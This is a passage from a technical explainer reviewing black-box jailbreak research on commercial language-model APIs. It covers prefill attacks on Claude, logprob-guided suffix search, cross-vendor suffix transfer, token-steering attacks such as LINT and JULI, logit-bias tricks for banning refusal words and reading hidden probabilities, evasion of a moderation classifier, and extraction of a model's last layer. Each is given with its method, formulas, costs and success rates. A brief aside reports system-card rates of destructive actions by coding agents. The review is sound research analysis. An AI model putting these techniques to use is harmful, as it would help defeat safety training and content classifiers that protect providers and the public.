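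Li and colleagues also combined prefill with ReNeLLM, an existing attack that rewrites the request and places it inside an invented scenario. The success rates below are from the model judge. Their other measure, string matching, was unreliable for most of the Claude tests because Claude's replies varied too much.

| Model | Fixed prefill | Optimised prefill | ReNeLLM alone | ReNeLLM and optimised prefill |
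|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 57.1% | 99.6% | 81.5% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.7% | 87.8% | 76.4% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 36.5% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 93.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0% | 99.2% | 89.6% | 99.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 12.2% | 63.7% | 85.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1% | 22.7% | 37.7% | 76.9% |

Two control tests suggest that the position and content of the text both matter. When Li and colleagues put irrelevant text at the start of the reply, between 1.2% and 7.9% of requests succeeded. When they asked for an agreeable opening in the prompt instead of writing it into the reply, at most 1.2% succeeded on any model. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, the fixed prefill succeeded only 4.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for irrelevant text, so its absolute effect was small.

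Optimising the prefill clearly helped on DeepSeek and Gemini, but the comparison is unfair to the fixed prefill because Li and colleagues allowed it fewer tries per request than the optimised one. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two independent tries with a 12.1% chance each would succeed 22.7% of the time, which is exactly the optimised prefill's success rate. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three tries at 4.0% would reach about 12%. Repeated tries on the same request are not really independent, as the 2024 results showed, so optimisation may have contributed something, but the Claude figures don't demonstrate it.

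The two Claude models resisted prefill far better than the other four, but refusal training may not be the only reason. Li and colleagues noticed that Claude's replies to the optimised prefills often broke off after a few words. They suspect that an output classifier, a separate system that reads what the model writes, detected harmful text and stopped the output, but they could not confirm this from outside. If they are right, the low success rates describe Anthropic's whole service, and the model itself may have been easier to break.

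Disguising the request removed much of this protection. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ReNeLLM alone succeeded on 37.7% of requests, and adding even the fixed prefill raised the rate to 72.7%. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same addition raised it from 63.7% to 74.4%. As in the 2024 experiments, prefill did much more when combined with a suitable prompt than it did alone.

In the two studies, prefill without a template worked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 36% of requests at the first try in 2024, but on only 12.1% in 2025. This doesn't show that Anthropic had improved the model, because the earlier prefill named the subject of the request and the later one was generic. Struppek and colleagues saw a similar gap on open-weight models. The studies also used different request sets and judges, and perhaps different releases of the model, since Li and colleagues used the one from October 2024.

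### What Anthropic's own tests show

Outside researchers can no longer run these experiments on new Claude models because Anthropic stopped accepting prefills from customers. Anthropic can still prefill its own models, and it reports some results in its system cards, the documents on capabilities and safety that accompany each release.

One source of these results is an automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through many simulated conversations and scores its conduct. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of reading notes on the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists "prefill susceptibility" among the qualities scored. The audit rates behaviour such as cooperation with misuse from 1 to 10, where lower is better. These scores can't be converted into attack success rates because they don't measure how many requests got a harmful answer.

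In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also used prefill to test whether the model would act recklessly as a programming agent. The model had to continue recorded sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same set of notes, gives the rate of destructive actions under the two prefill conditions as 18% to 25% for Mythos Preview and 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates measure how often the models damaged a user's files or systems during ordinary work. They show that the newer model was better at changing course after a bad start, but they don't measure whether it was better at refusing harmful requests.

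Claude's resistance to prefill attacks has not improved steadily. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most measures of alignment, including robustness to misuse, but had "a few minor regressions in prefill and harmful-system-prompt susceptibility". In a harmful system prompt, the operator instructs the model to misbehave. The 2024 attack on Claude combined the same two controls, prefill and the system prompt.

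Customers can't exploit the prefill regression directly, because Anthropic's API rejects the prefill before it reaches the model, but the model still has the weakness. In the earlier toy example, a model opened with an agreeable phrase 1% of the time and complied 90% of the time after doing so. Blocking prefill leaves the 90% unchanged, so an attacker has to raise the 1% some other way. If a prompt got the model to produce the agreeable opening half the time, the attack would succeed 45% of the time without prefill. Li and colleagues found that simply asking for the opening almost never worked, but the 2024 template broke Claude 2.0 on 92% of requests without prefill.

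Susceptibility to prefill also matters to anyone who can bypass the public API. For example, someone who stole the weights could prefill any text, as people already do with open-weight models.

Some releases also have different safeguards for different groups of users. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Fable 5, the public version, has extra classifiers for areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When they detect a risk in either of those two areas, they hand the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 goes to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Any weakness to prefill in the shared weights would exist in both, but a member of the public would also face the closed API and the classifiers. In the executive summary, Anthropic rates the model's alignment as roughly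 comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and slightly behind that of Mythos Preview, but gives no separate result for prefill.

Anthropic publishes success rates for some other attacks. Its October 2026 summary for Haiku 5.5 covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. On a benchmark that Anthropic did not build, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1% for Haiku 5.5. The summaries for Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 give no comparable figure for prefill.

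No one appears to have independently measured how well prefill works on any current Claude model. The most recent outside results seem to be from Li and colleagues on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Zhang and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4, and both models predate the change to the API. A new independent test would need Anthropic's cooperation, and Anthropic already gives some outside groups access before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research among the external testers, and Anthropic ran every evaluation that the card does not attribute to an external tester.

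## How do log-probabilities let an attacker search for a jailbreak without gradients?

With prefill, an attacker can write the agreeable opening that a safety-trained model almost never produces in response to a harmful request. OpenAI's GPT-4 models didn't accept a prefill, so attackers had to find a prompt that made the model write that opening itself. From December 2023, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, which attackers could use to measure how close each prompt came to producing the opening.

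### From gradient to score

Zou and colleagues published GCG, the gradient-based suffix attack, in 2023. The attacker picks a target opening with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_H$ and looks for a suffix $a$ that makes the model likely to begin its reply to the request $q$ that way. GCG measures progress with a loss that falls as the target opening becomes more likely:

$$L(a) = -\sum_{h=1}^{H} \ln P(t_h \mid q, a, t_{<h})$$

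Each round of GCG starts with the gradient of this loss, which estimates how much each possible replacement token would help at each position in the suffix. GCG then shortlists the most promising replacements, draws a random batch from the shortlists, runs the model on each altered suffix, and keeps the one with the lowest loss (*Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, 2024).

The attacker uses the gradient only to shortlist changes to the suffix, then chooses among them by computing the loss. The gradient therefore doesn't have to be exact, as *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) points out. An API that returns logprobs still lets the attacker compute the loss. If the target is a single token, the loss is just that token's logprob with the sign changed. Without a gradient, the attacker lacks only the shortlist and has to pick at random from all the possible one-token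 changes, of which there are 2.5 million for a 25-token suffix and a vocabulary of 100,000.

### Random search, step by step

Andriushchenko and colleagues do exactly that. They put the request into their prompt template, append a 25-token suffix, and choose an agreeable word as the target. Then they repeat three steps:

1. Replace a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix.
2. Send the new prompt and read the target's logprob at the first position of the reply.
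3. Keep the change if the logprob has gone up, and otherwise undo it.

Suppose a company trains a model not to reveal how films end, and someone searches for a suffix that makes the model reveal an ending anyway. The search might go as follows, with invented numbers.

| Query | Tokens changed | Target's logprob | Target's probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | −9.2 | 0.01% | Starting point |
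| 2 | 4 and 5 | −9.4 | 0.008% | Undo |
| 3 | 17 to 19 | −8.1 | 0.03% | Keep |
| 400 | 9 and 10 | −4.6 | 1% | Keep |
| 1,100 | 22 and 23 | −2.3 | 10% | Keep |
| 1,600 | 2 to 4 | −0.7 | 50% | Keep |

At the start, the model would write the target word about once in 10,000 replies. An attacker who saw only the text would need about 50,000 replies to each prompt to tell query 1 from query 3, because the word would appear about 5 times for one and 15 times for the other. With logprobs, one query each is enough. The advantage shrinks as the search makes the target word more likely, since a word with a probability of 10% appears about twice in 20 replies. Logprobs are therefore most useful while the model still refuses almost every time.

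*Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in attacks that steer each token of the reply. Estimating probabilities from sampled text gives sparse and noisy results, and repeating this for every token takes many queries.

A high logprob for the first word is only a proxy for what the attacker wants, which is an answer to the harmful request. As with a one-word prefill on Llama 2, an agreeable first word often isn't enough. The template partly compensates by asking for a whole opening that names the subject of the request, so a model that writes the first word tends to write the rest of the opening. But the search can still find a suffix that produces the right first word without producing the answer. When Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the suffix length on Gemma 7B, 60-token suffixes had the lowest attack success rate, although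 they didn't have the lowest average logprob for the target. With very long suffixes, the model often started agreeably and then answered some unrelated request.

### Why the target must already be on the list

OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Suppose the twentieth token in the film example has a logprob of −8.5. A change that raises the target from −9.2 to −8.7 still leaves it off the list, so the attacker can't see that the change helped. The attacker gets no feedback until a change happens to raise the target above −8.5.

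Andriushchenko and colleagues don't consider this limit critical, because a prompt can often bring the target into the top 20 before the search begins, which is partly what the template is for. An attacker can also get it there by starting from a suffix that already worked on an easier request, which they call self-transfer. Logit bias could also be used to recover logprobs outside the top 20, at least until OpenAI changed how it interacts with logprobs.

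Their tests on open-weight models show how much each part contributes, though on those models the attacker can read every logprob, not just the top 20. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the template alone never worked, adding the search raised the success rate to 50%, and starting from a reused suffix raised it to 100%. On Gemma 7B, the same three steps gave 20%, 84% and 100%. On Llama 3 8B, adding the search to the template was enough to raise the rate from 0% to 100%.

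The search did much worse on R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG suffixes. The standard template worked on 8% of requests, and the search with a reused suffix raised that only to 12%. A different template, which included an example of a harmful answer for the model to imitate, worked on 90% without any search. Adding a search for a different first word brought the rate to 100%. A search can apparently improve a template that already works well, but it may not help much when the model has learned to refuse the template.

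### Results on GPT models

The 2024 experiments covered three OpenAI models, with the same 50 requests and GPT-4 judge as the Claude tests.

| Model | Standard template | Template rewritten for this model | Best template, search and reused suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not needed | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | Not reported | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 72% | 100% |

Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned the template on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then complied with every request without any search. This result is therefore not a success for logprob attacks.

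The GPT-4 Turbo results are the clearest evidence that logprobs help the attack. The template alone worked on 14 of the 50 requests, and the full attack worked on 48. The rule-based judge gave almost the same success rate, 94%, so a judge that was too lenient doesn't explain the result. However, the researchers report the search and the reused suffix only in combination, so we can't tell how much each added on GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. They also don't report results for the template alone with as many tries.

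GPT-4o resisted the standard template completely, and adding random search made no significant difference. The researchers then rewrote the template, which raised the success rate to 72% before any search. They refined the new template by hand while watching the logprobs for one example request. They could see from the logprobs whether a new sentence in the prompt made the target more likely, so they were doing a slow, manual version of the same search. Logprobs therefore contributed to the 72% as well as to the 28 percentage points that random search then added.

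Andriushchenko and colleagues don't say how many queries the GPT attacks took. They allowed up to 10,000 rounds and up to 10 restarts, or about 100,000 queries for a single request, but they say one run was usually enough. The best guide to typical query counts is Llama 3 8B, though GPT-4 Turbo could have needed far more or far fewer. With a reused suffix, most requests on Llama 3 8B took fewer than 200 rounds, and fewer than 10% took as many as 4,000, which ran in about 21 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor.

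Noise in the logprobs made the search harder on OpenAI's models. When the researchers sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, with temperature zero and a fixed random seed, the logprob of the first token still varied. Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 0.5, and a change to the suffix lowers the target's true logprob by 0.1. An attacker who takes one reading before the change and one after will get a higher second reading about 44% of the time, and will keep a change that made the suffix worse. An attacker who treats a high reading caused by noise as the score to beat will also reject real improvements. The noise slows the search, but it didn't prevent the 96% result on GPT-4 Turbo.

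*Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies a search that needs no logprobs, but it uses logprob search as a comparison. Logprob search raised the success rate from 54% to 100% on GPT-4 Turbo, but only from 28% to 56% on the newer GPT-4.1 mini.

These figures aren't fully comparable with the 2024 ones. Zhang, Ding and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini as judges and counted any reply that a judge found harmful, while the 2024 study required a score of 10 out of 10. That may be why GPT-4 Turbo started at 54% in the newer study and 28% in the older one. If the newer judges are more lenient, 56% is a generous estimate for GPT-4.1 mini. Results from one small model also can't show whether OpenAI's newer models resist this attack in general, and there seems to be no published test of it on a more recent OpenAI model.

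### Using GPT-4's logprobs against Claude

Anthropic's API doesn't return logprobs, so nobody could run this search on Claude directly. The suffix that Andriushchenko and colleagues found on GPT-4 still worked on nearly every request for four of the seven Claude models with up to 100 tries. The single-try results are better evidence of the suffix's effect, because they can be compared with results for the same template without it. The researchers tested the template both as a single user message and split between the system prompt and the user's message.

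| Model | Split, no suffix | Split, with suffix | One message, no suffix | One message, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 70% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 90% | 6% | 2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 70% | 2% | 86% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 96% | 14% | 78% |

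The suffix clearly transferred to Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Claude 3 Sonnet, the template almost never worked alone, but with the suffix it worked on 86% of requests at the first try. The suffix made no difference on Claude 2.0. The paper lists a 100% success rate for the transfer attack on that model, but repeated tries with the template alone were enough to achieve it. On Claude Instant 1.2, the suffix made the attack less successful.

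Suffixes therefore sometimes transfer between companies' models, but an attacker can't tell in advance which ones will, and can't refine them in the same way on a model whose API doesn't return logprobs. Withholding logprobs still protected Anthropic's models less than one might expect, because attackers could use OpenAI's logprobs to find suffixes that also worked on Anthropic's models. A model's exposure to this attack therefore depends partly on what competitors' APIs return.

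### Choosing among the returned tokens

Other attacks leave the prompt unchanged and use the returned list to choose the words of the reply. An early example is LINT, introduced in *Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023). It works because a model that refuses still gives some probability to words that would start an answer.

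In the film example, the model's most likely first words might be "I'm", "Sorry", "That", "The" and "In", in that order. LINT makes the model finish a sentence from each of these words. "The" might lead to a remark that the ending would spoil the film, while "In" might lead to a description of the last scene. A separate language model scores how well each sentence fits the claim that the speaker is demonstrating what the user asked for. LINT keeps the best sentence and has the target model continue from it. If the reply returns to refusal or harmless advice, LINT cuts it at that point and chooses again.

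LINT needs two API features. Logprobs show the attacker which words are available, and prefill or a raw completion endpoint lets the attacker make the model continue from a chosen word, sometimes in the middle of a reply.

The paper's headline success rate is 92% on the first attempt, averaged over five open-weight models. Those tests used lists of the 1,000 most likely tokens, which no attacker could get from OpenAI. The chosen words often ranked far down those lists. On Llama 2 7B, the lowest-ranked word LINT needed for a successful answer ranked about 281st on average.

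Zhang, Shen and colleagues also tested three production models from OpenAI, whose API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. People checked the answers for relevance, completeness and clarity, a stricter test than most studies in this field apply. The second column of results is for LINT with a stock agreeable phrase at the start of the reply.

| Model, top five tokens only | LINT | Average queries | LINT with an agreeable opening | Average queries |
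|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 76% | 36 | 76% | 38 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, September 2023 version | 76% | 33 | 76% | 38 |
| text-davinci-003 | 46% | 104 | 92% | 22 |
| Llama 2 70B (open-weight comparison) | 8% | Not reported | 66% | Not reported |

The two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct behaved almost identically, so they should count as one test. Text-davinci-003 probably scored lower because the top five tokens often didn't include a word that led to an answer. Zhang, Shen and colleagues suspect that it knew less about harmful subjects, but that can't be the main reason, since it gave harmful answers to 92% of the requests once the reply had an agreeable opening. The short list also explains the results for Llama 2 70B, where it made the attack nearly useless until the opening was added. Capping the list can therefore do a lot against LINT alone, but much less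 when the attacker also controls the start of the reply.

JULI, an attack by Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025), in *JULI*, chooses every token this way. The researchers ran it through Google's API on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which returned the top five logprobs. At each step, the attacker asks for one new token and reads the list. A small network, trained on 100 harmful questions with answers, then adds a correction $B$ to each logprob:

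$$\ln \tilde{p}(x_n) = \ln p(x_n) + B$$

The attacker draws a token from the corrected probabilities, adds it to the reply, and sends the extended text back to get the next one, so a 300-token answer takes 300 calls. For tokens that aren't on the list, JULI assumes a logprob 10 below the fifth token's, so the network would need a very large correction to choose one.

Wang, Hu and Wagner went through written harmful answers and checked whether each next token was among the model's five most likely. On several models, more than 85% of the tokens were, so a list of five covers most of an answer. They interpret this as a sign that the model's knowledge of harmful answers leaks through its logprobs. Part of the result just reflects the predictability of language, because a good model would rank most words in any fluent text near the top. The result also fits the shallow-alignment hypothesis of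 Qi and colleagues.

JULI scored 4.19 out of 5 for harmfulness on Gemini 2.5 Pro, as rated by a GPT model. This score isn't a success rate, so it can't be compared with the percentages above. Wang, Hu and Wagner themselves warn that such ratings are usually too high, because the judge gives high scores to replies that merely agree to help or that contain gibberish. JULI also sends the model a growing partial reply at every step, which is the same control a prefill attack uses. The score alone therefore doesn't show how much the logprobs added.

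They class LINT as infeasible on current APIs because it needs the top 500 tokens, while the APIs usually return at most 20. LINT's own results with five tokens show that this is too strong, at least for OpenAI's completion models of 2023. The objection does hold for the weak-to-strong attack of Zhao and colleagues, which works out its correction from two smaller models, one safety-trained and one not:

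$$B = \lambda\left(\ln p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_n) - \ln p_{\text{safe}}(x_n)\right)$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The attack needs the weights of the two smaller models and the target's logprobs for the whole vocabulary, because a short list of logprobs leaves out the tokens that the correction is supposed to promote.

By September 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues had proposed a way to steer the choice of tokens without numerical logprobs. They observed that successful attacks make large changes to the model's probabilities at only a few positions, so the attacker can intervene only there. Their method still requires sampling the same position repeatedly and making the model continue from a partial reply (a prefill), so an API that rejects prefills would block it in this form.

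## What does logit bias add to log-probabilities?

A logprob search gets no feedback when the word the attacker wants is missing from the API's short list of likely tokens. Logit bias can put any token on that list. An attacker can also use it more directly, to stop the model from writing words of refusal. Both uses depend on the same change to the softmax. If the customer adds a bias $b_i$ to the logit $z_i$ of each token $i$, the probabilities become

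$$P_b(i) = \frac{e^{z_i + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + b_j}}$$

Adding a bias $b$ to only one token's logit multiplies that token's odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^b$. A token with a probability of 0.01% rises to about 1.5% with a bias of 5 and to 69% with a bias of 10.

### Banning refusal words

Suppose the model that won't reveal film endings starts its reply with "I'm" 95% of the time, "Sorry" 3%, "That" 1.5%, "Unfortunately" 0.49% and "In" 0.01%, and only "In" leads to an answer. A bias of −100 on "I'm" removes that word, and the softmax divides its probability among the others in proportion to their original probabilities. "Sorry" rises to 60%, but "In" only reaches 0.2%. If the attacker also bans "Sorry" and "That", "Unfortunately" rises to 98% and "In" to 2%. The attacker has to ban nearly every way of starting a refusal, or the model will mostly refuse in other words.

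A word can also have more than one token. The version with a space before it is a different token, so banning one leaves the other available. The same letters can also be split in different places. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) gives the made-up example of "abcdef", which could be "abc" and "def" or "abcd" and "ef". A model that can't use its normal token for "Sorry" could still build the word from smaller pieces. The attacker can't ban everything, because OpenAI's API accepted biases for at most 300 tokens when Carlini and colleagues described it in 2024.

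A ban on opening words also doesn't prevent a refusal later in the reply. The attacker could ban words such as "not" and "can't", but OpenAI's API applies one set of biases to the whole reply, and an answer may need those words. For example, "not" appears in both the refusal "I will not reveal the ending" and the answer "the hero does not survive". *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes this limit mathematically for a harmless purpose, adapting a model to a task without changing its weights. The ideal correction to the logits depends on the prompt and the text so far. A fixed set of biases can match it exactly only if the correction for token $y$ always has the form $\delta(y) + c$, where $c$ may change with the context but is the same for every token and so cancels in the softmax.

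The most similar attacks avoid these problems. JULI, from Wang and colleagues, applies its biases on the attacker's own computer, so they can change with every token. *Don't Say No* (2024) treats refusal as a list of phrases, such as "as an" and "sorry, i cannot", and optimises the prompt to make all of them unlikely. Neither attack shows how well a ban set through a provider's logit bias would work.

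Favouring an agreeable word instead of banning refusals has the same drawback. A bias large enough to force the word at the start would usually make the model repeat it at every later position. Carlini and colleagues deliberately made a model repeat one token so that a single call returned logprobs for several positions. A smaller bias might produce the word only once, but the attack would then be no stronger than a one-word prefill.

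Banning tokens with logit bias would work much better if a single token controlled refusal. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) proposes training a model with special tokens that do this, and warns that API users should not have access to the one that makes the model respond. A provider that used this design would also have to reject any logit bias on those tokens.

### Measuring a hidden log-probability

To measure a word's log-probability, the attacker only needs to bias the word enough to get it onto the returned list, even if the model doesn't write it. The bias distorts the reported log-probability, but the attacker knows how large the bias is and can correct for it.

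Let $r$ be a reference token that is already on the list, usually the most likely one, and let $i$ be the hidden token. The attacker adds $b$ to the logit of $i$ alone. The API then returns two logprobs:

$$lp'(i) = z_i + b - N' \qquad\qquad lp'(r) = z_r - N'$$

$N'$ is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. The attacker can't see it, but it is the same in both expressions and disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

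$$z_i - z_r = lp'(i) - lp'(r) - b$$

Suppose token $r$ has a probability of 0.9 and token $i$ has a probability of 0.000001. A bias of 14 multiplies the weight of $i$ by about 1.2 million, raising it to 1.203, while $r$ stays at 0.9 and all other tokens together stay at 0.1. The weights now total 2.203, so the API returns logprobs of −0.605 for $i$ and −0.895 for $r$. The formula gives −0.605 + 0.895 − 14 = −13.71, which is the difference between the two logits without the bias. A query without the bias gives $r$ a logprob of −0.105, so the logprob of $i$ is −13.71 − 0.105, or about −13.82, which corresponds to its original probability of 0.000001.

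Hayase and colleagues used a version without a reference token:

$$p_{\text{true}} = \frac{p_{\text{biased}}}{e^b(1-p_{\text{biased}}) + p_{\text{biased}}}$$

This takes one query instead of two, but the bias has to be about the right size. A bias that is too small leaves the token off the list, and one that is too large brings $p_{\text{biased}}$ so close to 1 that rounding destroys the information. In the example, a bias of 30 would leave all the other tokens with a combined probability of only about one in ten million. Hayase and colleagues set the bias to minus the logarithm of their best guess at the true probability, which brings the token to about 50% if the guess is right. They already had a good guess because each prompt differed by one token from a prompt they had measured before. Their first choice of bias worked more than 99% of the time.

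### Two attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo

Random search scores a prompt only by the first token of the reply. Logit bias lets an attacker compute GCG's full loss, which covers every token of the opening the attacker wants the model to produce.

*PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) did this on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose API returned only the top five logprobs. The attack gets its gradients from a proxy, the open-weight model Vicuna 7B. In each round, PAL uses the proxy's gradient to propose 128 changed suffixes and keeps the 32 that score best on the proxy. It then measures those 32 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and continues with the best one. In one variant, PAL also trains the proxy on GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to make the two models more alike.

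Measuring the full loss takes many queries. Each hidden logprob takes two, so an 18-token target takes 36 queries per suffix, and a limit of 25,000 queries would allow only 21 rounds. PAL saves queries by dropping a suffix as soon as the model's next token differs from the target.

Sitawarin and colleagues compared PAL with TAP on 50 requests from AdvBench. In TAP, one language model keeps rewriting the request and another rates the replies. The costs are averages up to the first success and include GPU rental.

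| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version | Cost | GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 80% | $1.34 | 58% | $1.68 |
| PAL | 78% | $0.24 | 70% | $0.53 |
| PAL with a trained proxy | 84% | $0.40 | 74% | $0.88 |

Two people read the replies and counted only those that were clearly harmful and useful to an attacker, which makes these figures more trustworthy than most. But they read one reply per round and counted an attack on a request as successful if any of those replies qualified, so many tries raise the rates. The TAP figure for the June version comes from TAP's own paper, which labelled only the reply that a judge model rated highest. PAL's lead of four percentage points there is a difference of only two requests, which means little. On the November version, Sitawarin and colleagues ran both attacks themselves, and PAL led by eight requests.

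Even the full loss only roughly predicts success. On the November version, 37 of the 50 requests succeeded, but the model wrote the target opening word for word in only 6 cases. Some of the other successful replies started with a slightly different phrase or went straight to the harmful content.

Sitawarin and colleagues did not try random search on GPT-3.5 Turbo, to save money, so it's unclear how much the proxy helped there. On Llama 2 7B, with the same limits on access, random search worked on 26% of requests and PAL on 48%, or 42% with a trained proxy. In a separate test with full access to that model's weights, their improved version of GCG got the exact target opening for 94% of requests within 1,000 rounds. When they replaced its gradients with random choices, the rate fell to 78%. An attacker who can measure the loss can therefore get most of GCG's success without gradients.

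Hayase and colleagues instead tried to make the model output one exact harmful string. Their target was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a text-completion model, rather than the chat model that Sitawarin and colleagues attacked. They kept the 128 best prompts found so far and changed single tokens in the best one to make 8,192 new prompts. They then ranked these with the open-weight model Mistral 7B and measured the top 32 through OpenAI's API. Because one set of biases applied to a whole reply, they measured one target token at a time and added the earlier ones to the prompt, which made long strings disproportionately expensive. They stopped measuring a prompt once its running total was worse than the totals of all the prompts they had kept, which cut the cost by about 30%.

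The attack worked on 79.6% of 574 strings for at most 10 cents each and on 86.0% for at most 20 cents. The whole experiment cost $80. The success rate was 97.9% for strings no longer than the 20-token prompt. A 40-token prompt worked on each of 39 longer strings that had failed, at an average cost of 41 cents.

The search achieved less than these numbers suggest. Hayase and colleagues started from a prompt that repeated the target string, and this alone produced 161 of the 574 strings. With random starting prompts, the attack worked on only 2 of the first 20. An attacker also learns nothing new when a model copies a string from its prompt. Exact strings matter more when other software acts on the output, for example when the string is a malicious command to a plugin. Only about 90% of the prompts worked again when retried, because OpenAI's model didn't always return the same result.

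The same kind of search works without logprobs or logit bias if an API returns another useful score. OpenAI's moderation endpoint rates text for several kinds of harmful content, and Hayase and colleagues used 2,000 requests to optimise one 20-token suffix to lower those ratings on 20 harmful strings. With the suffix, 99.2% of the other 554 strings passed without a flag, compared with about a third of the full set without any suffix.

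### Recovering the last layer of a model

An attacker who can measure the logit of any chosen token can repeat the process for the whole vocabulary. With the reference method, an API that returns five logprobs reveals four new logits per query, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries for a single prompt. That is far too many for attacks that need all the logits at every token of a reply, such as the weak-to-strong attack of Zhao and colleagues. But complete sets of logits contain information about the model's weights, and Carlini and colleagues used them to copy part of two OpenAI models.

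Their attack works because the last layer, $W$, turns a short list of numbers into a much longer one. Suppose the network in the toy model produces two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and the last layer gives "mat" the logit $u$, "sofa" the logit $v$ and "roof" the logit $u - v$. For "The cat slept on the", $u$ is 5 and $v$ is 3, so the logits are 5, 3 and 2. Other prompts give other numbers, but the logit of "roof" is always the difference of the other two, so the logits for all prompts lie on a plane when plotted in three dimensions. Anyone who notices this can tell that the network produces two numbers.

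In a real model, the list that enters the last layer has $h$ numbers, where $h$ is the hidden dimension. The largest LLaMA has an $h$ of 8,192, so its 32,000 logits can vary in only 8,192 independent directions. To find $h$, Carlini and colleagues collect the logits for more than $h$ random prompts in a matrix $Q$ and compute its singular values. Each singular value measures how far the data spread in one of a set of perpendicular directions. With exact arithmetic, exactly $h$ of them would be above zero. Rounding makes the rest slightly larger than zero, so they look for a sudden drop in the values.

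This gave a dimension within one of the correct value for five of six open-weight models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the missing 11 directions were too weak to detect at that model's usual numerical precision.

The same calculation, the singular value decomposition $Q = U \Sigma V^\top$, also recovers the layer itself in a scrambled form:

$$U\Sigma = W \cdot G$$

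$G$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. No attack through the API can remove it completely, because different versions of $W$, each with matching changes to the rest of the network, produce the same outputs.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost to find it | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
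| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 (chat) | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Extracting the full layers of ada and babbage cost less than $20 in total, and OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. The estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo in the paper's abstract is for the instruct model, and the chat model would have cost four times as much. To protect OpenAI's weights, the researchers didn't extract the GPT-3.5 layers, and they agreed not to publish the dimensions.

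Finlayson, Swayamdipta and Ren (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. With less than $1,000 in API calls, they estimated the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. They also note that customers could use the method to detect when a provider changes a model without announcing it.

Stealing the last layer doesn't make jailbreaks much easier. GCG needs gradients through the whole network, and the attacker still can't access the earlier layers. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the computation before the last layer isn't linear. They suggest that the stolen layer might improve other attacks, but didn't test this. The hidden dimension gives competitors a clue to the model's total size, which OpenAI had kept secret.

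Logprobs alone can also reveal which number format a model uses for its logits, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues show in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. The toy model's logprobs are −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17, and adding 0.17 to each gives whole numbers. With 20 logprobs, this would be very unlikely unless the original logits were whole numbers too. Real formats have finer steps than whole numbers, but the same reasoning applies. Their results suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use a 16-bit format.

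### What still works when the bias doesn't affect logprobs

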